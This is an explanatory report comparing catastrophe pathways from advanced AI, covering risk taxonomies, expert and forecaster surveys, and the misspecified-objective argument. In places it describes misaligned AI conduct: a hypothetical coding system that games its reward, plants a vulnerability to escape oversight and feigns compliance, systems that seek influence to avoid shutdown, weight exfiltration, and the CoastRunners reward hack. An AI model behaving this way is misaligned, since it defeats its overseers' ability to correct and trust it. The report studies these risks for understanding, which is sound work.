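# Which catastrophe pathways from advanced AI are taken most seriously

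## What counts as a catastrophe, and how the pathways are told apart

Advanced AI systems write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether such systems could cause a catastrophe, and about how. A pathway is a causal route from the development or use of AI to harm on a very large scale. One person may worry about a terrorist who gets an AI model's help with a pathogen, while another thinks that unlikely and worries about a system that its operators can no longer shut down. Comparing these worries requires knowing how bad each feared outcome is and where one pathway ends and the next begins. The literature has no settled answer on either point, but the rival answers are similar enough to compare.

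### Three levels of severity

A major harm event kills tens of people or causes very large losses. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The attack did not involve AI, but it gives an idea of the lower end of the scale.

Definitions of a global catastrophe differ by a factor of several hundred, from about a million deaths to a tenth of humanity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at roughly 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people today, but counts everyone affected, not only those killed. The 1918 influenza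 pandemic, one of its historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, or something like 3 to 6% of everyone then alive, and would fall short if only deaths counted. Mass unemployment that destabilised whole economies could meet this definition without any deaths.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, including permanent loss of control over its future. Unlike a global catastrophe, it allows no recovery. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A regime that nobody could ever remove, an example from Grey and Segerie, might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed comparatively few people. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, and most authors would agree, but a pathway that threatens many deaths is not necessarily the one most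 likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Some influential documents define these harms without a number. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines "severe harm" as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups catastrophic and existential risks together as those with widespread, hard-to-reverse consequences. Two authors who both call a pathway catastrophic may therefore have very different events in mind.

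### Two questions that separate most pathways

Most of the pathways in the literature can be sorted by whether a person intended the harm and whether the AI system pursued something its makers did not intend.

A pathway counts as misuse if a person intends harm and the AI system does what that person asks. The standard example is a hacker who directs a model against critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues also require that the user act against the developer's intent. This condition suits a company that wants to prevent customers from using its product to cause harm, but it excludes states and companies that build harmful systems on purpose. Grey and Segerie take a wider view and count states and corporations among the possible misusers.

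A catastrophe counts as misalignment if no one intended the harm and the AI system caused it by pursuing something its developers or users did not intend. Two of the most discussed pathways, misspecified objectives and power-seeking, are forms of misalignment. A misspecified objective is a goal or training signal that leaves out or distorts something people care about, so that pursuing it well does harm. Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because these help with other goals.

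These two pathways overlap. People who expect AI systems to seek power usually argue that the power would serve some misaligned objective the system already had. Shah and colleagues give an example in which one leads to the other. Developers train a system to write code and reward it for how many of its proposed changes go live. The system comes to pursue live changes instead of good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure of a task without doing what the measure's designers wanted. In training by reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. Later the developers trust the system more, give it more permissions and watch it less. It then plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code with no oversight, and it floods the codebase with poor work. The system has escaped oversight because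 doing so lets it get more changes live. If it also feigns compliance in the process, it is scheming.

These categories overlap only partly. An assistant that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings has a misspecified objective but little or no tendency to seek power. A system can also learn an unintended goal when the training signal contains no outright error. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits everything it saw in training and goes wrong only in new situations.

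An accident is serious harm that no person or AI system aimed at, caused by malfunction, operator error or unforeseen interaction. Accidents are hard to tell apart from misalignment, because in both cases a machine does something nobody wanted. Shah and colleagues, who call such accidents "mistakes", distinguish the two by what the system "knows". They call a harmful output misalignment if its cause lies within the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, and a mistake if the cause lies in surroundings that nobody told the system about. Their example of a mistake is a joke about death that would usually be funny, told to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

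This notion of knowledge is very broad. A model counts as knowing a factor if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the model can't put the factor into words. Under this definition of misalignment, a loan-screening program with a built-in bias against minority applicants is misaligned, though many readers associate the word with a scheming machine. The breadth is useful to engineers because it gives them a reason to look inside the model. It also means that evidence of misalignment in this sense is not by itself evidence of power-seeking.

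A single case can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

### Harm that no single choice explains

Until about 2019, many discussions of AI risk used only two categories, misuse and accident, where "accident" covered any harm from a system that behaved in unintended ways, including misaligned systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories leave out structural causes. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, but the conditions that made a bad outcome likely can arise much earlier.

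Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical case is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. For such cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose considering whether the risk would have fallen if any one agent had behaved differently. If it would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

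AI can change the structures in which people make decisions. For example, better data collection and processing might let one nuclear power track another's missile submarines. The second power, no longer sure that it could retaliate after an attack, would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. If war followed, AI would have contributed to it even if no autonomous weapon took part. Existing structures in turn shape how people build and run AI. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018 had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting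 their unit.

The Uber case does not quite pass the counterfactual check, since one different decision about the brake would have prevented the crash. It better illustrates that an accident can have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accordingly treat structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse. The DeepMind paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, instead makes structural risk a separate category. It covers harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This second sense of structural risk is the one that matters for comparing pathways.

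Negligence still fits these categories badly. A company that knows of a danger and releases its product anyway intends no harm, yet "accident" can sound too forgiving. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the post to mean that negligent but unintended events might make up even the majority of existential risk ("x-risk"), and placed such events between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" is the term that suggests nobody in particular was at fault.

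### How three classifications cut the same ground

Published classifications combine these ideas differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides a third classification, alongside those of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Google DeepMind. More than 100 independent experts wrote this scientific assessment for policymakers, advised by a panel that over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated. The table shows the nearest match for each pathway.

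| Pathway | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Misspecified objective | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
| Power-seeking | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
| Accident | Organisational risks | Mistakes | Malfunctions |
| Structural risk | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

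Only the top row matches well. "Organisational risks" and "mistakes" both concern accidents, but Hendrycks and colleagues mean a laboratory with a poor safety culture, which might leak a dangerous model or let someone steal it, whereas DeepMind's "mistakes" are short runs of outputs from a system that lacked some piece of information. The International AI Safety Report puts both unreliable systems and loss of control under one heading, "malfunctions". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter. "Malfunctions" high on a list of risks could therefore refer to a faulty medical chatbot or a machine takeover.

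The entries in the bottom row match even less closely. The "AI race" covers competition that drives companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. The Safety Report's systemic risks come from wide deployment across society, and the two it examines are effects on labour markets and on people's autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Grey and Segerie treat races and accidents as amplifiers rather than pathways, meaning that they make misuse, misalignment and systemic harm more likely and more severe.

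Much of the variation between classifications comes from their different purposes. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and warn that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact into crime, information, critical systems, social effects and catastrophe, and also notes that one incident often belongs in several areas.

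### One blackout under several headings

The pathways can overlap, as in this invented case. Two countries are in a trade war, and an export ban has cut one of them off from spare parts for its power grid. Its regional utilities compete for the few large factories still running. One after another, they give minute-by-minute control of the grid to AI agents, which can send more power through old lines than human controllers would risk. The agents are scored on cheap, uninterrupted supply, and wear on the equipment doesn't affect the score. In one region, an inspector has found a damaged line but reported it only on paper, and the controllers on duty stopped checking the agent's decisions long ago. On a hot evening the agent overloads the damaged line, which burns out. The failure spreads, and several dozen people die.

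In DeepMind's terms, the blackout is a mistake because the inspection report was missing. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The blackout could also count as misalignment, because the score that ignored wear is a fault in the training inputs. It is also structural if a utility that held back would only have lost its factories to a neighbour running the same agents.

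Hendrycks and colleagues would put the race for customers under AI race, and the paper report and idle controllers under organisational risks. The flawed score would go under rogue AIs, where they discuss systems that push a faulty objective to extremes, though "rogue" poorly describes a program that followed the score it was given. The International AI Safety Report would class the blackout as a malfunction. It would also treat the controllers' habit of trusting the machine as partly a systemic risk, since it calls this habit automation bias and discusses it as a risk to human autonomy. If a foreign hacker had used an AI tool to choose the evening and trip the line, every list would include misuse in addition to the other causes.

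The blackout is a major harm event by severity, far short of a global catastrophe. But events with higher death tolls are no easier to label, and this difficulty affects any count of events by pathway. A database that allows one label per event will attribute the blackout to a single cause, and that cause will depend on the classification used. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many did not fit cleanly into any one category.

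### What "taken seriously" can mean

People may say a pathway is taken seriously because experts rank it high in surveys, or because the argument for it is strong, whatever the surveys show. They may also be relying on controlled tests in which AI models behaved in the relevant way, or on harm that has already happened. Or they may mean that governments and companies have written the pathway into rules, for instance as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards.

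A pathway can score high on one of these measures and low on another. AI-assisted fraud has a long record of victims, but few people expect it to end civilisation. No existential catastrophe has an incident record, and nobody could learn from such a record if one did occur. According to the World Internet Conference, tests reveal dangerous capabilities, incident records reveal actual harm, and expert judgement has to cover long-term and extreme risks. The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence as robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from capabilities that do not exist yet. Shah and colleagues argue that precautions against severe harm have to start before there is clear evidence, because waiting to observe such harm is not an option.

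The DeepMind paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and sets aside mistakes and structural risks. It treats severe harm from mistakes as much less likely. It leaves out structural risks largely because a developer can do little about them without new norms and institutions, a reason unrelated to how likely those harms are.

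## What experts and forecasters rank highest

Surveys of experts since 2020 have produced widely different rankings of the most worrying AI pathways. Safety researchers asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe gave about half the probability to misaligned systems. Specialists asked only about the next five years gave their highest figures to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. Forecasters asked about an event that might kill as few as 50 people mostly expected infrastructure errors or cyberattacks. When thousands of AI researchers named their greatest worry in their own words, about one in thirty mentioned existential risk. The groups answered different questions, which explains much of the variation but not all of it.

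### If AI has already caused an existential catastrophe

In August 2020 a team sent an online survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five replied. The team asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened, with a sixth option for anything else.

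Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many systems that learned to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains that such systems would try to look good at their assigned tasks because that keeps them running and in charge of resources. In the third, AI systems pursue objectives that are easy to measure but misspecified, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war that AI had made worse and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

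The median answer for each of the five scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Despite these similar medians, few of the researchers thought all the pathways were about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

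The most informative figure is the median respondent's total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios, which was 50%. The separate medians for the three scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. Both figures can be right, as an invented example with three people shows.

| | Single hostile system | Influence-seeking systems | Easily measured goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
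| Ben | 0% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Chloe | 10% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe all give misaligned AI half the probability, but each considers a different scenario most likely. The median for each scenario is the middle of their three answers, so it doesn't reflect how high the top answer is. The three medians add up to 30%, while the median of their totals is 50%. Averages don't have this problem, because the scenario averages always add up to the average total. In the survey, each named scenario averaged between 15% and 18%, so the three misalignment scenarios together received roughly half the probability. The respondents therefore agreed more about misalignment in general than about how it would lead to disaster.

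About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since their first year in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they came to find the scenario less plausible. The estimates are shares of a fixed total, and most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Any share given to them left less for the other scenarios.

The survey does not measure how likely respondents thought an existential catastrophe was, so someone who put the chance at one in a million could have given the same answers as someone who put it at one in two. The survey is also six years old, and its respondents had seen nothing like today's AI agents.

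### Catastrophic harm within five years

In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries for absolute probabilities over a much shorter period. The survey ran between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's figures and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two futures: "business as usual", with no further measures aimed at AI risk, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

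The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant to this report. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters varies by risk.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts in this risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
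| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | 71 |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation lowers the misalignment figure by 8 points to 9%, which implies 17% under business as usual. "Lack of capability or robustness", the entry closest to plain malfunction, is between 5% and 10% under mitigation, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and it is not among the five that stayed above 10%.

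The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few risks means little. The study's headline list of the five most severe risks includes false information and leaves out misalignment, although the experts gave misalignment the higher chance of catastrophe. The list ranks risks by average severity across all five levels, so a risk that is almost sure to do substantial damage can rank above one that will probably do little but might do an enormous amount. The probability of the top severity level is a better guide to catastrophic risk.

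"Dangerous capabilities", the entry with the highest figure, covers AI systems that can deceive, design weapons, break into computers, persuade people or copy themselves. It counts the resulting harm whether a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction caused it, so it is not a pathway in the sense used here. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only cases in which a person uses AI as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. The 21.5% therefore reflects specialists' worry about what AI systems will be able to do, and doesn't show whether they worry more about misuse or misalignment.

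Mitigation changes the ranking of the risks as well as their levels. Competitive dynamics drops by 10 points to 7%, while environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stay above 10%, as do three of the risks in the table. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also best placed to capture its benefits.

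These estimates are weak evidence that races between developers are easy to fix. The experts may have thought so, but they may also have thought that countermeasures were already under way, and a high estimate has more room to fall. The question also assumes that companies and governments have made an effort, when a race is dangerous largely because it gives each of them a reason not to. Because the team described the mitigations in a single sentence, different experts probably imagined different policies.

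### How much the MIT figures can bear

The estimated chance of catastrophe within five years, one in five, is high partly because the study defines catastrophe broadly. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths count as catastrophic, but so do $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state or a "global breakdown of truth and trust". If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

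These conditions differ greatly in severity. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI is responsible for only part of this, but an expert who added up losses over the period could reach "catastrophic" without expecting any deaths.

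The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up too. The team invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People worried about AI are more likely to spend three rounds answering questions about it. Specialists in each risk rated it, and they may be especially alarmed by the subject they chose to study. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, describes a broad panel that included corporate risk managers, professors, policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, but the team did not select them for their forecasting record.

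The 24 figures can't be simply combined either. The experts put 18 of the risks at 10% or more. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. If they were so closely linked that either all or none occurred, the chance could be little more than the highest single figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

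### Fifty deaths or eight hundred million

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. This wave is especially useful because the same people considered both a fairly small disaster and a global one.

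The smaller event was AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put its probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

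Accidents therefore rank very high, and AI takeover is not among the leading causes. Misalignment could still be behind some of the "errors in infrastructure", because that phrase describes where the harm appears, not why the system failed. The blackout imagined earlier would fit it whether one blamed the agent's score or the missing inspection report.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents how likely AI was to lead to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Respondents considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

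| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk by 2100 five times as high. Optimists and pessimists both argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to alarm governments into acting first. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

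These figures cover AI catastrophes of every kind, so they don't show which pathway the experts had in mind. They also exclude harms without mass death, which the panel considered in separate questions. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that by 2040 two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian. A person could be very worried about AI and political power and still give a low probability of mass death.

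The institute had asked about catastrophes of this size before, in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in that tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% in the table, which is for a much lower death toll. Forecasts for nearer dates are somewhat more comparable. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 2030, drawn from the tournament and a later forecasting study. The new forecast for slow progress falls within that range, and the one for rapid progress is about three times its upper end. Some of that gap would exist even if nobody had changed their mind, because the 2026 panel was told to assume rapid progress.

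### What researchers name without a list

Everyone in these panels chose from a fixed list of options. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers a survey in which a University College London team asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common topic was malicious use (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, concentration of power to 3.9% and existential risk to 3.4%.

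Karanam concludes that most researchers are preoccupied with how people use AI today, not with extinction. That seems right as a description of what comes to mind first, and the share who named existential risk was about the same in universities as in industry. But the 3.4% who named it does not show how many researchers take existential risk seriously, because the question was about their greatest worry, not about probability. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass unemployment could reasonably answer "jobs".

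The ranking also depends on how finely the coder divides the answers. Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) are separate topics, but many people would group them as worries about losing control of powerful AI. Together they come to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because some answers received more than one label. Worries about how people use AI would still rank higher if grouped the same way, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Few of those answers gave details, so one that called AI "a powerful tool" that could fall into the wrong hands might refer to making a bioweapon or to writing a student's essay.

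One of the MIT panel's questions fell between these two styles. All 272 experts saw the full list of 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them on average, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

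### Testing the explanations

The table sets the four rankings side by side. The MIT and LEAP entries refer to their questions about the source of harm.

| Respondents | Harm in question | Horizon | Ranked highest | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, assuming AI caused one | None | "Other", with the five named scenarios almost level | About half, over three scenarios |
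| 272 AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks | About 17% |
| Experts and superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Infrastructure errors; cyberattacks | Not among the leading causes |
| AI researchers who gave 3,718 answers (Karanam) | Any worry | None | Malicious use | 4.0% for alignment and control |

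The size of the harm explains much of how the pathways rank. An infrastructure error can easily kill 50 people, but it is hard to see how one could end humanity's future, whereas a hostile system that nobody can switch off might. This fits the table, where accidents lead at the low end and misalignment gains ground at the top. Within a single panel in the MIT study, misalignment similarly overtakes false information when only the catastrophic level counts. The rankings also depend on which kinds of harm the scale includes. Power centralisation can rank high on the MIT scale because lasting authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic there, but it would probably rank lower on a scale that counted only deaths.

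Different thresholds don't fully explain the gap between the LEAP and MIT panels. Both used the same financial threshold, and LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is far easier to reach than MIT's million, yet LEAP respondents gave lower probabilities for the same period. Assuming that a major event happens by 2050, they saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Applied to the experts' 62%, that makes about 16% for AI harm of every kind, less than the MIT panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. The intangible harms on the MIT scale explain some of the gap, and so may the difference between one event and losses that build up over five years. The gap also arises partly because the MIT figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians, which are unaffected by how high those answers are.

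The time horizon affects the size of the estimates. In LEAP's rapid future, the forecast for a global catastrophe rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. It is much harder to tell whether a longer horizon also changes the order of the pathways, because each of the four rankings has a single horizon or none. The MIT panel gives only weak support to the idea that a short horizon favours misuse over misalignment. Misuse might be expected to lead because it needs only today's systems and a willing criminal, while misalignment may need more capable systems. But the panel's experts looked just five years ahead and still put misalignment at about 17%, within a few points of weapons and cyberattacks.

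Question wording has its largest effect on structural risks, which will look less serious in a survey with an open question than in one with a list. Competitive dynamics ranked near the top when the MIT team listed and defined it, but only 0.2% of the UCL answers mentioned geopolitics, the topic that covered competition and conflict between countries. Some people with the same worry probably wrote about profit-driven development (3.2%) or the speed of progress (1.6%) instead. Even so, hardly anyone names a race as their main fear without being prompted, perhaps because people tend to name the harm a race could lead to.

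Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. A preference for alarming answers does not fully explain this gap, because superforecasters gave the higher figure for a smaller disaster in the LEAP survey, 70% against the specialists' 62%. Superforecasters' caution may apply mainly to unprecedented events. Within the MIT panel, the choice of respondents affected some risks more than others. Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th by severity when specialists in that risk rated it, but eighth when everyone picked their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed near the top both times, as did power centralisation, which makes their position more credible.

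People who worry about misalignment tend to attribute differences in concern to familiarity with the arguments, and think most AI researchers would worry more if they knew them. That could explain the difference between the 2020 respondents, who thought about these arguments for a living, and the researchers in the UCL survey. But the difference could equally arise because people who find the arguments convincing are the ones who go to work on AI safety. The 69% who lowered their estimate for the single hostile system are a further complication, because among people who had spent years on the subject, the best-known version of the argument became less convincing relative to others. A better test would be to survey researchers before and after they read the arguments, and compare them with colleagues who had not read them.

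### Probabilities without a mechanism

A more basic objection to all of these surveys is that a respondent can assign 10% to a catastrophe without having any idea how it would happen. Chin complains that discussions of catastrophic AI risk often lack concrete steps from the hazard to the harm, and the surveys support this complaint. In 2020, "other" got the highest median, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never been written up in public. The MIT experts had definitions for every risk, but two of them could give the same figure for power centralisation while one pictured a monopoly and the other a dictatorship, and the average of their answers would not measure the likelihood of either.

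In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe they haven't thought of, and that many possible ones have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. Relying on past events makes this worse, because people tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is about as bad as things get, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and colleagues propose that analysts speculate more, and do so systematically, by generating and refining catastrophe scenarios as part of estimating the risk.

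This argument supports asking people to imagine catastrophes more than it supports the percentages in most surveys, where respondents give a number without first writing out the steps. The Delphi method partly addresses this, because the experts had to read each other's reasons before they revised their answers. Those reasons are in some respects more useful than the averages. On misalignment, one expert predicted that by 2030 AI models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which would enable sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another doubted that AI tools could create their own goals yet, and a third argued that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. Saeri and colleagues found experts especially divided over misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to start from. They describe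 their figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. A larger panel would not settle whether an AI system could acquire a harmful goal without anyone intending it, because that depends on how training works.

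## Why a badly specified objective could end in catastrophe

An AI system could do great harm by pursuing exactly the goal its designers gave it, even if nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions. Designers can write down only part of what they care about. A system that optimises hard for that part will sacrifice the rest whenever doing so advances its goal even slightly, and a more capable system can take this trade-off further.

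Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave the argument its best-known form in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car only to reach the airport as fast as possible. The car would sacrifice comfort, obedience to traffic law and the safety of pedestrians to save time. A system sacrifices an omitted variable only when that helps with the stated ones, so the car would leave the radio alone, because changing the station saves no time. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Russell also expected capable systems to preserve themselves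 and gather resources for their tasks, but the argument about specification doesn't depend on any power-seeking.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than poor engineering, so more careful design would not be enough to solve it. They compare an AI's objective to a contract between people, which never covers every circumstance. Human employees fill the gaps with a sense of what their community regards as wrong, but a machine that only maximises a reward has no such sense.

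The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, to train an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way. On average it scored 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Here, the small rewards made circling the best strategy.

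The boat did no damage outside a video game, and a different scoring rule would have stopped it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defends the argument but concedes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually patch the objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. It proves that when an agent can choose among all possible strategies, including randomised ones, two different reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. Nearly every proxy can therefore fail, but this does little to help the argument, because a proxy that fails this strict test may still do its users very little harm.

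### What an omitted good can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled when a badly specified objective causes great harm. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designer gives the machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine improves its score step by step.

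In an invented example, a town has 12 units of resources to divide among housing (a), roads (b) and clean water (c), and the value to its residents is ln a + ln b + ln c. With logarithms, each doubling of a good adds the same amount of value, and the total falls without limit as any good approaches zero. The town's planning system maximises ln a + ln b, which leaves out water. The last column of the table shows the value to residents if each good were valued at its square root instead of its logarithm.

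| Housing, roads, water | System's score | True value (logarithms) | True value (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 | 6.00 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 | 5.31 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 | 5.00 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 3.58 | Falls without limit | 4.90 |

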